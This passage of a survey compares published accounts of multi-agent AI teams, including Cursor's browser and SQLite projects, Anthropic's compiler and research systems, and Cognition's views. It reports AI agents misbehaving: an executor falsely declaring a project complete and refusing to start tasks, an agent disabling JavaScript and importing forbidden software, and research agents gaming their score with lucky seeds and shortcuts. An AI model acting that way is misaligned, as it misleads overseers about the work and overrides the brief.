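Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have published accounts of larger teams than those in the controlled comparisons. Some of these teams worked on one project for days or weeks. Both companies sell the agents they describe, and neither reports how a single agent with the same budget did on the same work. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how large teams fail than of whether the work needed a team.

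| Project | Structure | Agents | Time | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research feature | Lead agent with subagents | 3 to 5 subagents at a time | Minutes | Answers with citations | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Cursor's web browser | Planners and workers, after equals failed | About 2,000 at the peak | 1 week | Over 1 million lines of code | Trillions of tokens |
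| Cursor's copy of the SQLite database | Planners and workers | Not reported | 4 hours to pass 73–85% of the tests | Later passed every test | $1,339 to $10,565 |
| C compiler at Anthropic | Equals | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines of code | Just under $20,000 |
| Research on training methods at Anthropic | Equals | 9 | 5 days | Score of 0.97, against 0.23 for two people | About $18,000 |

### A lead agent for research questions

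Claude's Research feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's documents. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead then starts several subagents at once, which search in their own context windows and return their findings. The lead either combines the findings or starts more subagents. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

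In an internal Anthropic test, a team with a Claude Opus 4 lead and smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. Anthropic gives only this relative figure, which could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The team did best on questions with many independent parts. For example, when asked to identify the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

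The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic attributes the teams' success mainly to this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. However, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

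Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, or kept searching for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear limits. The lead's prompt also includes suggested team sizes, ranging from one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

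The lead in the 2025 system still waited for every subagent in a batch to finish, and it could not redirect one that went off course. Anthropic thought most coding was a poor fit for such teams, because it has fewer parts that agents can do independently.

### Cursor's twenty equals

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, 2026) describes Cursor's attempt to build a web browser from scratch. The first team had no planner. Agents of equal status used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and they had to lock the file before updating it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

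Lin then removed the lock and made writes fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser. Locking therefore explains much of the lost time, but it doesn't explain why the agents were cautious.

*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes two planner-led designs that Cursor tried and later abandoned. In one, a planner fixed the plan in advance, an executor led the workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the team could not correct a bad direction until the next round. In the other, a single executor planned and assigned the work, reviewed and merged it, and decided when to stop. It began doing the work itself, refused to start more than a few tasks, and announced that the project was complete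 when it was not.

The design Cursor kept gives each agent a narrower job. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers edit their own copies of the code, have no information about the rest of the team, and send one report to the planner that requested the task. Cursor also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

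Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that most commits (saved sets of changes) did not conflict, because the planners gave workers tasks that barely overlapped. The team peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but that can't have lasted long, since the whole project's nearly 30,000 commits would have taken only 30 hours at that rate.

Outsiders could not run the browser at first. Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Lin later explained that Cursor deliberately tolerated a small, steady number of errors. When it required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stop the whole team, because many agents rushed to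 fix it and got in each other's way. Tolerating errors means that somebody has to repair the code before release.

A week later, the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, but it did so slowly and without JavaScript, which an agent had switched off. The agents had also brought in existing page-layout software, although Cursor wanted a browser built from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, which did not specify which parts the agents had to write themselves.

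That same month, Willison reported that one engineer working with one agent had built a basic page renderer in three days, in 20,000 lines of code. The engineer steered that agent, whereas Cursor's team of agents ran unattended, so the two projects aren't directly comparable. But Cursor's million lines are clearly a poor measure of how much of a browser its agents built.

### When planners duplicate each other's work

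Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) describes a later test in which Cursor compared its old team design with a new one, using the same models and amount of time. The task was to rebuild SQLite, a database, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet, and they did not know that Cursor would grade them on hidden tests made up of millions of database queries. Depending on the models, the new design passed 73% to 85% of the hidden tests after four hours, and the old one passed 11% to 77%.

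Both designs had planners, but the old design's planners could work on the same problem without knowing about each other. Using the model Grok 4.5, the old team produced 68,000 commits and more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Lin stopped it after just under two hours. Its most contested file had edits from 1,173 agents. The code contained three separate SQL packages because several planners had built the same component. The old hierarchy had therefore moved the problem of coordinating equals from workers to planners. The new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

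Cursor changed many things at once to fix this. Planners now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and record them in shared documents. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and when a file grows too large, the system blocks changes until another agent has split it up. Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer and wrote its own version control software. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, but it shows that two planner-led teams with identical models can perform very differently.

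The choice of worker model had the largest effect on cost. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Planning cost $1,192 and $928 respectively, so almost all of the saving came from the workers. Claude Fable 5, a stronger planner, did not lower the total further. Its planning cost slightly less than Opus 4.8's, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

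Lin found similar quality with every mix of models, whereas weaker models lowered the scores of planner-led teams in Kim and colleagues' scaling study. The difference may come from the task, since a detailed manual lets a planner write precise instructions, or from the far larger token budgets of Cursor's teams. It could also be luck, since Lin reports only one run for each mix.

### Sixteen equals and a C compiler

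*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a successful project that had no central planner. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own software container with a copy of the code. The agents claimed tasks by adding small lock files to the shared repository. When an agent finished, it merged its changes, removed its lock file and stopped, and a new session started in a clean container. The agents did not message each other, and each usually picked the next most obvious problem.

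Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler that can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed by the code.

The compiler still needs GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block commits that broke existing code. He tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, which suggests that the team had reached the limit of what its model could do.

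### Nine researchers with a forum

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic also gave a team of equals an open research problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training data. On the paper's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Nine Opus 4.6 agents worked in separate environments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code through a common store. They could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked.

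The team reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, but they only tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Wen and colleagues did not report what one agent would have achieved in 800 hours.

One experiment compared two teams of nine agents. Agents on one team each began with a different research direction, and agents on the other received none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. Among these accounts, this is the only direct test of how a team of equals should divide its work.

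The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. They chose random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a training run, that happened to give good scores. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, it gained only half a point, which could have been due to chance.

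### Separable work and a check for each agent

Carlini's project contains the best evidence on why peer-to-peer coordination sometimes works. At first, the compiler the agents were building failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different one and use it to check its fix. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, a single huge task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

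Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, and an agent could narrow it down by handing some of those files back to GCC. Different agents could now look for different bugs. With the same model, claims and team size, the team went from productive to stuck and back again, depending on whether the work came in separate pieces with a check for each.

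Both advantages were weaker for Cursor's peer agents. The parts of a browser depend on one another, and Lin describes specifications, compiler errors and screenshots as the agents' feedback. A screenshot can show that a page looks wrong but not which agent should fix what. The SQLite teams could not use the hidden tests either, but they had planners to divide up a detailed manual.

Other differences between the two projects could matter. All of Cursor's agents locked the same coordination file, whereas each of Carlini's agents claimed a single task, so its claim rarely held up another agent. Carlini also had a newer model. Opus 4.5, one of the models Cursor started with, could build a compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler could not compile any large real project.

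In both successful projects, the agents treated each other as equals, but people did part of a planner's job by making the work separable. Carlini wrote the tests and the GCC comparison that divided the work, and Wen and colleagues chose the starting directions.

Relying on a check also has a drawback, as Wen and colleagues' agents showed. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem.

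### Cognition's case for a single agent

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition's Walden Yan (2025) names AutoGen and OpenAI's Swarm as examples of the wrong way to build agents. He describes a hypothetical planner that divides the job of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to combine them.

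Giving every subagent the original request would help, but the subagents would still lack the earlier conversation and the tool results that led the planner to divide the task as it did. Yan therefore recommends sharing full records of the work. Even with full records, subagents working at the same time can't see each other's current choices, so the bird and the background could each satisfy the request and still have clashing styles. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. A single agent avoids this because all its decisions are in one history. For very long tasks, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history, though the summary can lose details just as a handoff can.

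Yan's argument applies mainly to agents that write. Anthropic's research subagents only gather information, so they can duplicate work but can't leave incompatible code behind. The compiler is harder to reconcile with the argument, because 16 agents wrote it in parallel. However, the C language and the test suites had already settled many of the decisions the agents could have disagreed on. Some of the damage Yan predicts still occurred, as agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

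Ten months later, Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) accepted teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Yan points out that the browser and the compiler had simple, verifiable criteria for success, which most real software lacks. Cognition now runs a reviewer on Devin's code that finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent, which is nearly the opposite of Yan's 2025 advice to share everything. Yan's explanation is that a long history makes a model less attentive, and that a reviewer with a fresh context has to question choices the writer took for granted. Wu and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping OptiGuide's Safeguard separate. Yan does not report the reviewer's false alarms or how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own code.

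Cognition had less success with a small model that could consult a larger one. The small model often misjudged when to ask for help and what to ask. Pairing two strong models worked better, because each could take the subtasks it was best at.

Devin can also manage other Devins on larger projects. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and they assumed that the other agents knew what they knew. Workers did not share discoveries relevant to the others unless Cognition had specifically prepared them to. Yan still dismisses networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction", and expects a manager to divide the work and combine the results.

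### Orchestrators in business systems

Microsoft also advises companies to put one agent in charge, but partly for control. In its *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026), an orchestrator checks whether an employee's question is within the system's scope before passing it to specialist agents. The specialists query company data, run code in a sandbox and use confidential documents that may inform an answer but must not appear in it. If the agents were peers, each one that could receive a request would need its own scope check.

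Microsoft does not recommend starting with such a team. A single agent serving one team in one region needs only a basic deployment, and the developer can add more safeguards as agents, users and regions are added. Each region should have its own deployment, identity, network and recovery plan.

The example combines several customers' systems into one and gives no team sizes, costs or failure rates, so it is evidence of what Microsoft recommends but not of how well the design performs. As of October 2026, Microsoft still offered its store for agents' saved state and its recovery of interrupted long runs only as previews, which it does not recommend for production use.
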